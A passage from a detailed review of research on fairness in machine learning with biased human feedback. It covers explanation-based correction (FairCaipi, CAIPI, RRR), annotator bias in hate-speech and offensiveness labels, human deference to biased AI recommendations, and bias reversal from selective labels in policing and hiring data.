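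A counterexample works by pairing a woman with a man who has the same qualifications and the same label, which gives the model no evidence that gender predicts the label. But the man gets the woman's label even when it is wrong. If a prejudiced user rejects a qualified woman and the model agrees, the correction adds a rejected man with the same qualifications, and the model learns to reject both.

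Whether this helps overall depends on whose labels are in the majority. In the first hiring example, the best classifier would approve 1,500 people in Group A, of whom 1,350 have positive labels, and 500 in Group B, of whom 225 do. If the same rule is best for both groups and no other feature reveals a person's group, then giving everyone a twin in the other group would make 1,575 of every 2,000 labels for people who should be approved positive, or 79%, and the model would correctly approve them all.

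If Group B were three quarters of the population and the annotator flipped 90% of its positive labels, only 585 of the 2,000 labels (29%) would be positive, and the model would reject everyone in both groups. Corrected explanations can thus repair biased labels, but in this example they do so because the other group's labels outnumber the biased ones.

A prejudiced user could also avoid the check, because step 3 doesn't ask for a reason. If the model would approve a woman and the user rejects her, the algorithm treats the rejection as a correction. In Heidrich and colleagues' experiment, about 35 of the 100 rounds ended at step 3. About 30 produced a counterexample, and in the rest the user accepted both the prediction and the explanation.

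### Results on German Credit

That experiment used the German Credit data, which cover 1,000 loan applicants. In the data, 72% of the men and 65% of the women are rated good risks. Heidrich and colleagues started with 550 labelled cases, kept 150 as the unlabelled pool and tested on the other 300. They compared FairCaipi with a plain model and with reweighing, an older weighting method that aims for demographic parity.

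| Measure | Plain model | FairCaipi after 100 rounds | Reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds gap | −0.157 | −0.091 | −0.182 |
| True positive rate gap | −0.051 | −0.030 | −0.124 |
| False positive rate gap | −0.262 | −0.152 | −0.240 |
| Demographic parity gap | −0.089 | −0.045 | 0.000 |
| Accuracy | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

Zero means no gap, and a negative parity gap means the model rated women as bad risks more often than men. The equalized odds figure is the average of the two rates below it. This is a risky way to measure equalized odds, because a gap favouring men in one rate could cancel a gap favouring women in the other. Here, though, both gaps have the same sign.

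FairCaipi roughly halved the parity gap and cut the equalized odds gap by about two fifths. Reweighing eliminated the parity gap, as it is designed to, but left a larger equalized odds gap than the plain model had. Heidrich and colleagues conclude that FairCaipi is better than Reweighing on every measure except parity.

The evidence for this is thin. If the test set resembles the full dataset, it includes only about 33 women with bad credit records, and changing the predictions for four of them could account for the whole improvement in the false positive gap. Slany (2025), one of FairCaipi's designers, acknowledges in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* that the experiment was run only once, so there are no standard deviations.

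The gain in accuracy is also uncertain. A model that rated every applicant a good risk would be right about 70% of the time, and the text of the FairCaipi paper gives the starting accuracy as 75%, not 73%. If the plain model learned only from the original 550 cases, some of FairCaipi's advantage may come from the 100 labels it gained during the experiment rather than from the counterexamples.

The user was a program, which matters most for the question of biased feedback. The program took its labels from the records, which the experiment treated as correct, and flagged an explanation as biased whenever gender had a SHAP value above 0.005 in the forbidden direction. The experiment therefore tested a fixed rule against using gender, applied without error or prejudice.

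Heidrich and colleagues also want FairCaipi to detect bias in its users and warn them when a correction, or a failure to correct, worsens the fairness measures. In the abstract they list this among the method's abilities, but in the discussion they describe it as a proposed design that still needs user studies. The equal opportunity measure could also miss a user's prejudice, as in the earlier example of a hundred men and a hundred women, because the published algorithm computes the measures from the labelled cases, which include the user's own answers. The parity measure avoids this problem but depends on equal base rates.

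Proxies are another problem. If the model rejects people with employment gaps, and most of those people are women, gender itself may have a SHAP value near zero. The rule then doesn't detect the bias, and swapping the gender of a case changes nothing that the model uses. Heidrich and colleagues expect their method to fail on such indirect bias. Slany adds that even direct bias is corrected only if users can recognise it.

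### Explanation feedback for images

Some of a model's bad reasons are easier to point out in photographs. For example, a model that sorts photos of people into men and women may rely on the objects around them. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) tested whether feedback on explanations could get such a model to rely on the person instead. They collected 1,830 photos, each showing one person, with equal numbers of men and women, and compared three ways of using the feedback.

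CAIPI adds copies of a photo in which the person is unchanged but the colours of the background are distorted. "Right for the Right Reasons", or RRR, leaves the photos alone and adds a penalty to the training objective:

λ · Σ A_d · (∂/∂x_d Σ log ŷ_k)².

Here A_d is 1 if pixel d belongs to the background and 0 if it belongs to the person, x_d is the pixel's value, and ŷ_k is the predicted probability of class k. The derivative is large when a small change to the pixel would change the prediction, so the penalty discourages the model from using the background. The third method combines the other two.

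The table shows the starting model and four of the 22 settings that Satriani and colleagues tried. The Dice score measures how well the region that influenced the model overlaps with the person, where 1 is a perfect match. The error rates in the last column follow from the published figures if the test set was half men and half women.

| Setting | Dice score | Accuracy | Women's share of all errors | Error rate, women and men |
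|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0.316 | 74.6% | 53.8% | 27%, 23% |
| CAIPI, uncertain photos, one copy each | 0.343 | 75.4% | 52.8% | 26%, 23% |
| CAIPI, confident photos, five copies each | 0.502 | 66.1% | 52.0% | 35%, 33% |
| RRR, confident photos | 0.356 | 72.4% | 53.0% | 29%, 26% |
| Combined, confident photos, one copy each | 0.463 | 74.9% | 53.2% | 27%, 24% |

Feedback clearly changed what the models focused on, but it had a much smaller effect on fairness. Satriani and colleagues cite the third row as an example of a fairer balance because women's share of the errors fell from 53.8% to 52.0%. But the model made so many more errors overall that women's error rate rose from about 27% to 35%. The model in the second row did better for both groups, though it classified only two more of the 257 test photos correctly. Women's share of the errors rose in five of the 22 settings.

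Feedback on photos that the model classified correctly and confidently usually worked better than feedback on uncertain ones, which is the opposite of the standard advice for active learning. A plausible reason is that a confident model may have found a shortcut, which its explanation reveals. An algorithm that only queries uncertain cases would seldom show the annotator such an explanation.

Here, too, a program gave the feedback. It used an exact outline of each person and treated everything outside it as irrelevant. The outlines included clothing, so the feedback couldn't discourage the model from relying on stereotypes about dress. Human users would have to decide what is relevant, and someone who thinks an apron is good evidence that the wearer is a woman wouldn't correct the model for relying on it.

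### Differences between annotators' reasons

People who agree on a label may still disagree about the reasons for it. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) asked 744 people to label short texts and highlight the words that supported their choice. The participants came in equal numbers from six groups: younger and older people who were Black, Latino or white. They judged whether reviews were positive or negative in two tasks and answered common-sense questions in a third.

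To separate reasons from labels, the researchers looked only at texts that all six groups had labelled the same way. The groups still highlighted different words. White annotators' choices were on average the most similar to other people's, while young Black annotators' choices differed most, especially on the reviews.

The researchers then compared the highlights with the words that mattered most to 16 language models. On the reviews, the models mostly matched older annotators better than younger ones. Averaged over the models, the match was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups was 0.054. Larger models did not have smaller gaps. A model whose labels closely matched a group's labels did not necessarily match the group's reasons, so checking only the labels would miss this difference.

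The study had only one annotator per group for each text, so it can't show whether two young Black annotators would agree with each other more than with anyone else. Its tasks also gave annotators little opportunity to express prejudice. But the results matter for projects that combine highlights by majority vote, because this method discards words that only a minority of annotators consider important, even when everybody agrees on the label.

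*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) later examined a more sensitive task, judging whether tweets are sexist, and compared annotators' labels rather than their reasons. The odds that a Black annotator would label a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a white annotator, while the odds for a Latino annotator were 0.46 times those for a white annotator. If a white annotator had a 50% chance of calling a tweet sexist, a Black annotator would have about an 85% chance and a Latino annotator about a 32% chance. The annotator's gender and age made no significant difference.

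These ratios are large, but demographics and unexplained error together accounted for only 8% of the variation in labels, far less than the tweets themselves. A team that picks annotators by demographic group would therefore learn little about how any one of them will label or explain a tweet.

### Hate-speech models trained on reasons

The most direct tests of whether learning from human reasons makes a model fairer come from hate-speech detection. Many detectors flag harmless posts because they contain a word such as "Muslim" or "gay". Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) published *HateXplain*, a collection of posts in which annotators highlighted the words they based their labels on. They reported that models trained on these highlights were less biased against the communities that hate speech targets.

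Several teams built on this in 2022. *Why Is It Hate Speech?* (2022) describes a model that learns to fill in missing highlights before it learns to detect hate speech. Mehra, Subramaniam and Kundu (2022), in *Exploring Hate Speech Detection with HateXplain and BERT*, hid the names of the targeted communities during training and reported less bias. *ER-Test* (2022) covers another kind of feedback, a list of group names that the model should ignore. Like the rule in FairCaipi, this list comes from someone who has already decided what the model should not use, and it doesn't depend on annotators being open about their own reasons.

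More recent results cast doubt on the idea that matching human reasons more closely makes a model fairer. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained a model to concentrate its attention, the weight it gives to each word, on the highlighted words. The table compares this model with earlier ones, all built on the language model BERT.

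| Model | Match with human highlights | Toxic v. normal posts, both mentioning a community | Toxic posts without a mention v. normal posts with one | Toxic posts with a mention v. normal posts without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without highlights | 0.130 | 0.762 | 0.709 | 0.757 |
| Mathew and colleagues' training | 0.120 | 0.807 | 0.745 | 0.763 |
| Filling in missing highlights | 0.141 | 0.815 | 0.748 | 0.854 |
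| Eilertsen and colleagues | 0.539 | 0.714 | 0.718 | 0.835 |

The last three columns are AUC scores for ranking toxic posts above normal ones. A low score in the fourth column means the model tends to flag harmless posts that mention a community, and a low score in the fifth means it misses attacks on communities.

Mathew and colleagues' training improved all three fairness scores, although the match with human highlights fell slightly. Eilertsen and colleagues achieved by far the closest match but scored lower than plain BERT in the third column. Differences in set-up may explain part of that lower score, since their model scored about 0.72 or less in that column even without highlights.

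Their comparison within a single set-up is more reliable. As they increased the weight on human highlights from zero to its maximum, the match between the words the model attended to and the words people highlighted rose from 0.019 to 0.572. The score in the third column, which measures how well the model tells toxic from normal posts about a community, barely changed, staying between 0.711 and 0.722.

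One likely reason is that the method uses highlights only for posts labelled offensive or hateful. Nobody explains why a harmless post is harmless, which a model that overreacts to group names would need to learn. Attention also shows which word matters but not how the model interprets it. The model correctly classified one friendly post containing a reclaimed slur as inoffensive, even though nearly all its attention was on the slur.

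All these scores treat the annotators' labels as correct. If annotators call a harmless post in African American English offensive and highlight a dialect word, this training teaches the model to focus on that word, and the test counts flagging the post as correct. The scores also measure bias against the communities that posts mention, not the people who write them, so they don't capture bias against a dialect.

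When Eilertsen and colleagues removed 335 test posts whose labels seemed inconsistent, accuracy rose from 0.696 to 0.814 and fairness also improved. But they found those posts by analysing the model's predictions, and judging by the figures, the model had got about 300 of them wrong. Removing so many errors would raise any model's accuracy, so this is weak evidence that the model was right and the labels were wrong. The researchers accept that some of the posts may reflect legitimate disagreement.

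### Testing a biased explainer

Whenever feedback on reasons reduced a gap in the FairCaipi and image experiments, the feedback came from a rule that gender or the image background should not count. No experiment described here used feedback from an annotator known to be prejudiced in both labels and reasons.

An experiment could keep the labels fixed and vary only the reasons given for them. A simulated annotator might reject half of all qualified women in every run, but cite gender as the reason in one run, employment gaps in another, and whatever an impartial judge would say in a third. Since the labels would be identical, any difference in fairness would come from the reasons. A second experiment could pair correct labels with prejudiced reasons to show how much damage the reasons can do by themselves.

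The experiments would also have to vary the strength of the bias and the size of the disadvantaged group, because counterexamples that help a small group can harm everyone when the group is large. They would have to vary the link between gender and the other features too, because swapping gender leaves its proxies unchanged. Some runs should have one person label the data and another, with or without the same prejudice, judge the explanations.

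The experiment needs two comparison runs: one with the same labels but no reasons, to test whether the reasons add anything, and one with a fixed rule against using gender, to test whether a person adds anything beyond the rule. The results should come from many repetitions and include each group's error rates, measured against true labels that the learner never sees. Real annotators would then need to replace the simulated ones, because people may accept a model's suggestion that they would not have made themselves.

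## Experiments with people who give the feedback

Researchers program the prejudice into a simulated annotator, so they know exactly what it is. They have to measure the prejudice of real annotators, and its size depends heavily on what the annotators are judging.

### Dialect, beliefs and offensive-language labels

In African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not limited to them, "his ass" can simply mean "him". Perspective, a widely used commercial toxicity detector, gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) looked for the source of such scores in the labels that crowd workers had given to tweets in two large collections. They used a program to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in the dialect. These estimates correlated with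 the label "offensive" in one collection (0.42) and "abusive" in the other (0.36).

Models trained on these labels repeated the pattern. A classifier trained on the first collection flagged 46% of the African American English tweets that annotators had not called offensive, but only 9% of such tweets in white-aligned English. Yet it was more accurate on the African American English tweets, at 94% against 88%, the same reversal as in Li and colleagues' Twitter experiment.

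The correlations don't prove that the annotators were wrong. The first collection came from a search for terms on a hate-speech list, and that search could have returned different mixtures of tweets from the two dialects. Sap and colleagues also say they assume neither dialect is more toxic on average.

Their experiment with 1,351 tweets is better evidence. One group of workers saw only the text, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the text said that 42.5% of the African American English tweets could offend someone, compared with 33.1% for those who knew the dialect and 30.1% for those who considered race. Considering race also cut the share of these tweets that workers found offensive themselves, from 26.9% to 18.0%.

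Some of the labels depended on missing context. But the study had no true labels to compare them with, so the workers may have become more lenient instead of more accurate. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, also measured the annotators' beliefs. They asked 641 people to rate 15 posts, of which five were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five were merely vulgar. The participants completed several questionnaires, including an established scale of racist beliefs. People who scored higher on that scale tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57). They also had a weak tendency to rate the posts in African American English as more racist (a correlation of 0.09).

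Based on the squared correlations, racist beliefs accounted for about 33% of the variation between annotators on the anti-Black posts and less than 1% on the dialect posts. Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the dialect posts, so hiring more Black annotators might do little to reduce this bias. In a follow-up with 173 annotators and 571 posts, conservatives rated posts in the dialect as somewhat more offensive and more racist, but the annotator's race again had no detectable effect.

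### Counterfactual queries

Questionnaires are a poor way to screen annotators, because people can guess their purpose and answer accordingly. *Measuring Social Biases of Crowd Workers using Counterfactual Queries* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020) proposes hiding a test for bias inside the ordinary task. For example, workers might rate how likely defendants are to reoffend, on a scale from 1 to 5. A worker first sees Melvin Stewart, a 44-year-old Black man charged with burglary who has three prior convictions, and much later sees William Mulligan, a 43-year-old white man with the same charge and record. The new name and age make the repetition harder to notice.

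The worker's bias score is the average absolute difference over n such pairs:

bias = (1/n) Σ |label(Qᵢ) − label(CQᵢ)|.

Here Qᵢ is the original profile and CQᵢ is its counterfactual version. A team could discard the labels of workers with high scores or give those labels less weight.

The method needs no true labels, so it can detect prejudice that fairness measures computed on the annotator's own labels would miss. If an annotator rejects qualified women with employment gaps but accepts men with the same gaps, the pairs will show it. But like FairCaipi's gender swaps, the pairs do not detect a rule that treats everybody with a gap alike.

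The formula also fails to distinguish prejudice from inconsistency. An unprejudiced worker who chooses at random between ratings of 3 and 4 will give different ratings in half of the pairs and score 0.5. A worker who adds a point for the Black defendant in half of the pairs, and is otherwise consistent, gets the same score. Keeping the sign of each difference would distinguish the two workers, because the first worker's average would tend towards zero. But even with 20 pairs, which take 40 labels, that average could easily be 0.3 above or below zero. Signed differences would also cancel out if a worker were harsher on Black defendants in some cases and on white defendants in others.

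Ghai and colleagues presented no data, and neither did *Demographic Biases of Crowd Workers in Key Opinion Leaders Finding* (2021), a position paper with a similar proposal.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) uses a related design in a parole experiment, but to compare groups instead of scoring individual workers. The researchers copied each criminal history into four profiles: a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. They drew names and ages at random from the matching group. Because all four groups had the same criminal histories, those histories couldn't explain a difference in how often participants granted each group parole.

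### Errors or legitimate perspectives

A counterfactual query counts any difference between the two answers as bias, but whether a difference is an error depends on what the label is supposed to record. The 2019 Twitter experiment, for example, asked workers to take the author's likely race into account. A reclaimed slur can be friendly from one speaker and hostile from another, and an annotator who understands this would get a worse bias score than one who doesn't.

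The argument for calling such differences errors is that labels usually have a purpose, which annotators can fail to serve. Whether a defendant reoffends doesn't depend on what the annotator believes. Even with offensive language, workers changed their answers when they learned about a tweet's dialect, which suggests they had misread it. And if people with racist beliefs are less likely to recognise anti-Black posts as racist, treating their answers as one valid view among many builds their prejudice into the label. On this view, people who know the dialect and the context should decide the true label by applying a clear definition.

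The opposing view is that offensiveness depends partly on the reader. In the 2021 study, people with more traditional values found swearing more offensive, with a correlation of 0.25, and this does not seem to be a mistake. Black annotators also rated the anti-Black posts somewhat more offensive than white annotators did, at an average of 3.85 compared with 3.59 out of 5. If most annotators are white, a majority vote can erase that difference. Sap and colleagues therefore suggest modelling the spread of answers, or how answers vary with identity and belief, instead of reducing them to one label.

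In their follow-up study, two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. Suppose only the two Black annotators find a post offensive. If the true label is the typical reader's reaction, the majority is right to call the post harmless. If it is the reaction of the people the post is about, and they are Black, the majority is wrong. If it is the distribution of reactions, the label should show that one third of the annotators found the post offensive. The same model could be fair when judged against one of these labels and unfair when judged against another.

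Whether annotators count as biased depends largely on what they are asked, so a project team has to choose the question before it can say which of them are biased. People can hardly be wrong about whether a post offends them, but they can be wrong about whether speakers of a dialect would find it hostile, or whether it breaks a written rule. The argument for treating disagreements as differences in perspective is weaker for loans and parole, where there is an outcome to predict, but people still disagree about what a fair decision would be.

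### Asking lay people to make a model fairer

In *Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (2023), Taka, Nakao and colleagues let people without a background in AI give a model feedback based on their own ideas of fairness. In the first study, 58 participants spent 20 minutes reviewing the model's decisions on loan applications. They could mark a decision as fair or unfair, and change how much weight the model gave to each feature. If a participant called a decision unfair, the researchers reversed it, added the case to the training data and retrained the model.

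The second study had 66 participants and retrained each person's model during the session. Participants could see how each piece of feedback changed two fairness measures and could undo it.

The table shows what happened when the researchers pooled everyone's "unfair" marks into one model. The parity ratio is the lowest group's approval rate divided by the highest group's, so 1 means no gap. The odds gap averages the differences in true and false positive rates, so 0 means no gap.

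| Measure | First study, before and after | Second study, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Parity ratio, gender | 0.76, 0.77 | 0.85, 0.83 |
| Parity ratio, marital status | 0.65, 0.68 | 0.71, 0.75 |
| Parity ratio, age | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.68, 0.63 |
| Odds gap, gender | 0.15, 0.14 | 0.14, 0.16 |
| Odds gap, marital status | 0.27, 0.24 | 0.24, 0.23 |
| Odds gap, age | 0.43, 0.43 | 0.34, 0.39 |

Pooled feedback made the model slightly fairer in the first study. In the second, it made the model fairer by marital status but less fair by gender and age, although participants could see the measures. The studies used different training data, and the second began with a fairer model, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of showing the measures. Accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points in the first study and 0.7 in the second.

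Models trained on one person's feedback varied much more. In the first study, about a quarter of participants made the parity ratio for gender worse, and many of them worsened other measures too. Almost everyone narrowed the odds gap for gender, but most people widened it for marital status and age. The participants' own age, gender and ethnicity did not predict who improved the model.

Pooling participants' feedback could even reverse its average effect in personal models. In the second study, the odds gap for age narrowed by about 5% in the average personal model but widened by 13% in the pooled one. When the researchers also used the feature weights participants had chosen, the gap narrowed by 7% and widened by 24%, respectively. Taka and colleagues note that many participants had judged the same applications, so the pooled data contained repeated cases, possibly with conflicting labels.

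The participants also had different goals. In the second study, when asked what fairness meant, 31 of the 66 participants chose treating people the same whether or not the law protects them, 25 chose avoiding disproportionate harm to protected groups, and 9 chose treating similar people alike. In the first study, more participants changed the weight of car ownership than that of any other feature, usually reducing it. No standard fairness measure covers car ownership.

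When training a model, it matters whether participants were judging fairness or correctness, although Taka and colleagues argue that asking this isn't helpful. Someone might reasonably object to rejecting an applicant for not owning a car, even if that applicant would fail to repay. Reversing the decision would then add a false label to the training data. Lowering the weight on car ownership would address the complaint without changing the label.

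### Teaching the annotator

Instead of correcting biased labels, a team could try to change the person who gives them. Yang, Yamashita and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People*, built a system that works as follows:

1. A participant judges 100 profiles, either predicting who has a high income or deciding who is a credit risk.
2. The system fits a logistic regression model to these answers, as an estimate of how the participant decides.
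3. It trains another model on the same answers, with a penalty for violating demographic parity.
4. It picks cases on which a correction should move the participant closest to the fairer model, and shows the answer that model recommends.
5. It displays the features that matter most in each model, so that participants can compare their own criteria with the fairer ones.

Step 4 assumes that people learn from a correction much as a model learns from a training example. If w is the participant's estimated set of feature weights and w* is the fairer set, the system chooses the case that minimises

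‖w − η · ∂L/∂w − w*‖²,

where L is the error on that case and η is the assumed speed of learning.

The researchers tested 459 people and kept 99 who gave favourable judgements to white people or men at least 3 percentage points more often than to others. About half received the guidance. The rest saw only figures on their own judgements, such as that they had predicted a high income for 25.4% of white people and 12.2% of others. Both groups went through five rounds of feedback and practice, then judged another 100 profiles.

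Many participants in both groups became fairer, and the guidance had no significant advantage over the figures alone. But guided participants changed more of the features they relied on, became less confident in their own fairness and were more likely to say they had reconsidered what fairness requires. Nineteen of the 49 noticed a specific bias of their own, such as relying too heavily on education or job title.

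Twenty-one of the 49 accepted the advice after examining it, 11 rejected it, and 4 wanted to follow it but couldn't work out how. Those who rejected it mostly disagreed with the system's criteria or saw no reason to call them fair. Of the 50 people who saw only figures, 14 objected to equalising the rates at all, and 5 were confident they were already impartial. Some participants overcorrected and began to favour women or non-white people.

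The improvement is hard to interpret because every participant received some kind of feedback. The threshold for "biased" was also low, at 3 points. With about 37 white and 63 non-white profiles, someone who picked at random, giving each profile a one-in-five chance, would reach it about a third of the time. Some people labelled biased would therefore have looked fairer on a second test without any help. Participants were also told to equalise the rates and could earn a bonus for doing so, unlike annotators on an ordinary project.

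Equal rates were the right target here because Yang and colleagues had chosen profiles with the same share of positive true labels in each group. But many people who saw only figures adjusted their totals without changing their criteria, so they could reach equal rates with inaccurate labels.

### When the model influences the annotator

In the parole experiment, 48 people made decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. They showed significantly less bias by sex and ethnicity with the chart than when they decided alone. However, Daish and colleagues had balanced the recommendations across groups, so following them would make anyone's decisions fairer, and adding the chart improved fairness only marginally. The chart could not have helped people identify a biased model, because the researchers generated its figures at random.

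Following an AI does harm when its recommendations are biased. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to screen resumes for 16 occupations. Each scenario had two white candidates, two equally qualified candidates who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, and a fifth who was clearly unqualified. Participants had four minutes to choose three people, so anyone who rejected the unqualified candidate had to favour one racial group. They chose first without AI and then with simulated AI recommendations.

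| Recommendations | White share of recommendations, high-status and low-status jobs | Chance that participants favoured white candidates, high-status and low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49%, 41% |
| Neutral | 50%, 50% | 49%, 54% |
| Moderately favouring white candidates | 74%, 77% | 75%, 70% |
| Always favouring white candidates | 100%, 100% | 90%, 85% |
| Moderately favouring the others | 26%, 24% | 25%, 23% |
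| Never recommending white candidates | 0%, 0% | 9%, 14% |

Without AI, participants showed no significant racial preference. With biased recommendations, they mostly followed the AI, whichever group it favoured. Participants who favoured white candidates still chose one non-white candidate, so the 90% figure for high-status jobs means that each white candidate had about a 95% chance of selection and each non-white candidate about a 55% chance, compared with 75% for every candidate without AI.

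Scepticism about the AI's recommendations gave people limited protection against their influence. People who called the recommendations poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the AI never recommended white candidates for those jobs. Neither implicit associations between race and status nor stated beliefs helped to predict decisions, so screening out prejudiced annotators might not prevent this effect. Participants who took a test of implicit associations before screening resumes chose candidates who defied racial stereotypes about 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

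A rough way to measure this deference is to assume that people follow the AI with probability d and otherwise decide as they would alone. For high-status jobs, the shifts from 49% to 90% and from 49% to 9% both imply a d of about 0.81. For low-status jobs, d is about 0.74 when the AI favours white candidates and 0.67 when it favours the others. These values are probably too high for labelling in general, because the candidates were equally qualified and following the AI was an easy way to break a tie.

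An annotator's deference to the model matters in active learning if the annotator sees the model's prediction before giving a label. In the first hiring example, ordinary training on biased labels produced a model that rejected everyone in Group B. Suppose a fair annotator now takes over. This annotator should give positive labels to 90% of the people in Group B whom the best classifier would approve. But if the annotator sees "reject" each time and follows it with probability d, only 90% × (1 − d) of them will get positive labels. When d is one half, that is 45%, the same as with the prejudiced annotator. If d is above 0.44, most of these labels are negative, so even a fair annotator can't correct the model.

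Uncertainty sampling may make people more likely to rely too much on AI. Wilson and colleagues cite research showing that people are less likely to do so when a task is easy, and the cases where a model's predictions are uncertain are often hard for people too.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants in which AI systems amplified human biases and people then adopted the amplified biases. The effect was significantly larger than when people interacted with each other. Glickman and Sharot attribute this both to AI's tendency to amplify bias and to how people perceive AI.

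A small imbalance in labels is enough to start such a loop. Suppose annotators approve 47 of 100 borderline women whom the model cannot distinguish. A model that always gives the more likely answer will reject all of them. If annotators see these predictions and follow them a fifth of the time, they will approve only about 38 of the next 100. Balancing the original labels would have taken 6 extra approvals, but balancing the new ones would take 24.

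Asking people for a label before showing them the model's prediction keeps the prediction from directly influencing that label. FairCaipi does this, although what its users learn from an explanation could still influence their later labels. Taka and colleagues' participants saw the model's decision first. In one version of the first study's retraining, the researchers also added every decision marked "fair" to the training data, with the model's answer as the label. A participant who accepted a biased decision as fair would therefore have helped train the next model on it.

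A project that needs to show annotators the model's predictions could hide them for a random sample of queries. Comparing the labels given with and without predictions, separately for each group, would measure how strongly the predictions influence annotators.

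## Evidence from hiring and policing

An annotator labels every case they judge, rightly or wrongly, but police officers and recruiters often decide whether anyone will learn the right label. Officers find out whether a pedestrian is carrying contraband only if they search that person, and a firm finds out how well applicants do the job only if it hires them. Such data have selective labels, meaning that they include outcomes only for people a decision-maker selected. A prejudiced decision-maker distorts the data by choosing whose outcomes are recorded, even if those outcomes are all correct.

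A model trained on these records can predict either the decision, such as whether officers searched someone, or the outcome, such as whether the search found contraband. The decision resembles the labels in earlier experiments because it is the biased person's own answer. The outcome doesn't come from that person's judgment, so a model trained on it may do better than the people whose decisions produced the data.

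### Bias reversal

Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show that a model trained on outcomes can favour the group that the decision-maker disfavours. The more prejudiced the police are against a group, the lower the risk the model predicts for that group. They call this bias reversal, and their model of it has five steps:

1. An officer stops someone and sees things that the record will include, such as age, race and location, and things it will leave out, such as behaviour.
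2. From all of this, the officer correctly estimates the chance that the person is carrying contraband.
3. The officer searches a white person if that chance is at least c, the cost of a search relative to the value of a find. For a Black person the bar is only c − τ, where τ measures the officer's prejudice.
4. The record gives a result for everyone the officer searched and for nobody else.
5. A model learns to predict contraband from the recorded features, using only the people who have a result.

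Suppose police stop 1,600 Black people who look identical in the records. Judging by their behaviour, 400 have a 5% chance of carrying contraband, 400 have a 15% chance, 400 have 25% and 400 have 35%, for an average of 20%. The table shows the expected results at three levels of prejudice.

| | No prejudice (bar at 20%) | Some prejudice (bar at 10%) | Extreme prejudice (no bar) |
|---|---|---|---|
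| People searched | 800 | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| Finds | 240 | 300 | 320 |
| Finds per search | 30% | 25% | 20% |
| Searches per person stopped | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Finds per person stopped | 15% | 19% | 20% |

A model trained on search results learns the share of searches that find contraband. For Black people, this share falls as police prejudice grows, because a lower search threshold brings in people who are less likely to carry contraband. If white people have the same mix of risks and always face the 20% threshold, their share stays at 30%. The model therefore rates white people as riskier than Black people when the police are prejudiced, although both groups carry contraband equally often.

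The reversal depends on officers acting on information missing from the record. If people's behaviour revealed nothing more about their risk, everyone with the same recorded features would have the same risk. A lower bar would then add new kinds of people to the data without changing the predictions for anyone else.

Bias reversal also concerns only the direction of change. Rambachan and Roth argue that if the resulting model is unfair to Black people, a model trained on the searches of unprejudiced officers would be even more unfair to them. They don't claim that the first model is fair.

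In hiring, prejudice keeps people out of the data instead of adding them, but the same logic applies. Suppose the four risk levels are now chances of doing a job well, and a manager hires anyone whose chance is at least 20%. Of the people hired, 30% do well. If the manager raises the bar to 30% for Black applicants, only those with a 35% chance are hired, so a model trained on employees' performance will predict 35% for Black applicants and 30% for white ones. Prejudice moved the prediction towards the true average of 20% in the policing example. Here it moves the prediction further away, but in favour of the group that the manager held back. Lowering the bar to help a group has the opposite effect, because the group's recorded performance gets worse and the model then predicts worse performance for its applicants.

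### When the model inherits the bias

A model that predicts the officers' decisions reproduces their prejudice. In the example, searches per person stopped rise from 50% to 100% as the police become more prejudiced, so the model recommends searching more Black people. The same happens if everyone the police did not search is recorded as carrying nothing, because the model then learns the rate of finds per person stopped, which rises from 15% to 20%. Rambachan and Roth prove that both targets inherit bias. The second mistake is easy to make, because a database that lists only successful searches, or only job offers, doesn't distinguish people who failed from people who never had a chance.

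Removing race from the model can also undo the reversal, unless the other features reveal race. Prejudiced officers search extra low-risk Black people, whose recorded features may be more common among white people. If so, the results of those searches will lower the predictions mainly for white people.

A fairness constraint can even restore the original prejudice. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) give conditions under which a model that satisfies equal opportunity or equalized odds on selected data remains unfair in the whole population. The model is unfair to the same group that received less benefit of the doubt in the past.

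For example, suppose half of the qualified applicants in each group score high on a test and half score low. A manager gave low scorers a chance in Group A but not in Group B. On the manager's records, a model that approves only high scorers has a true positive rate of 50% in Group A and 100% in Group B. To equalise these rates, the model could turn away half of Group B's high scorers. Among all applicants, its true positive rate would then be 50% in Group A and 25% in Group B. Without the constraint, it would have been 50% in both. Blum and Stangl's theorem for this constraint doesn't apply here, because it assumes people are missing from the records at random.

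### The stop-and-frisk simulation

New York's police recorded over 4 million stops and over 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013 under the Stop, Question and Frisk programme. Rambachan and Roth used these records to check whether their results hold with real features and a finite amount of data. They kept only stops of Black and non-Hispanic white people that led to a search, since the other stops have no search result.

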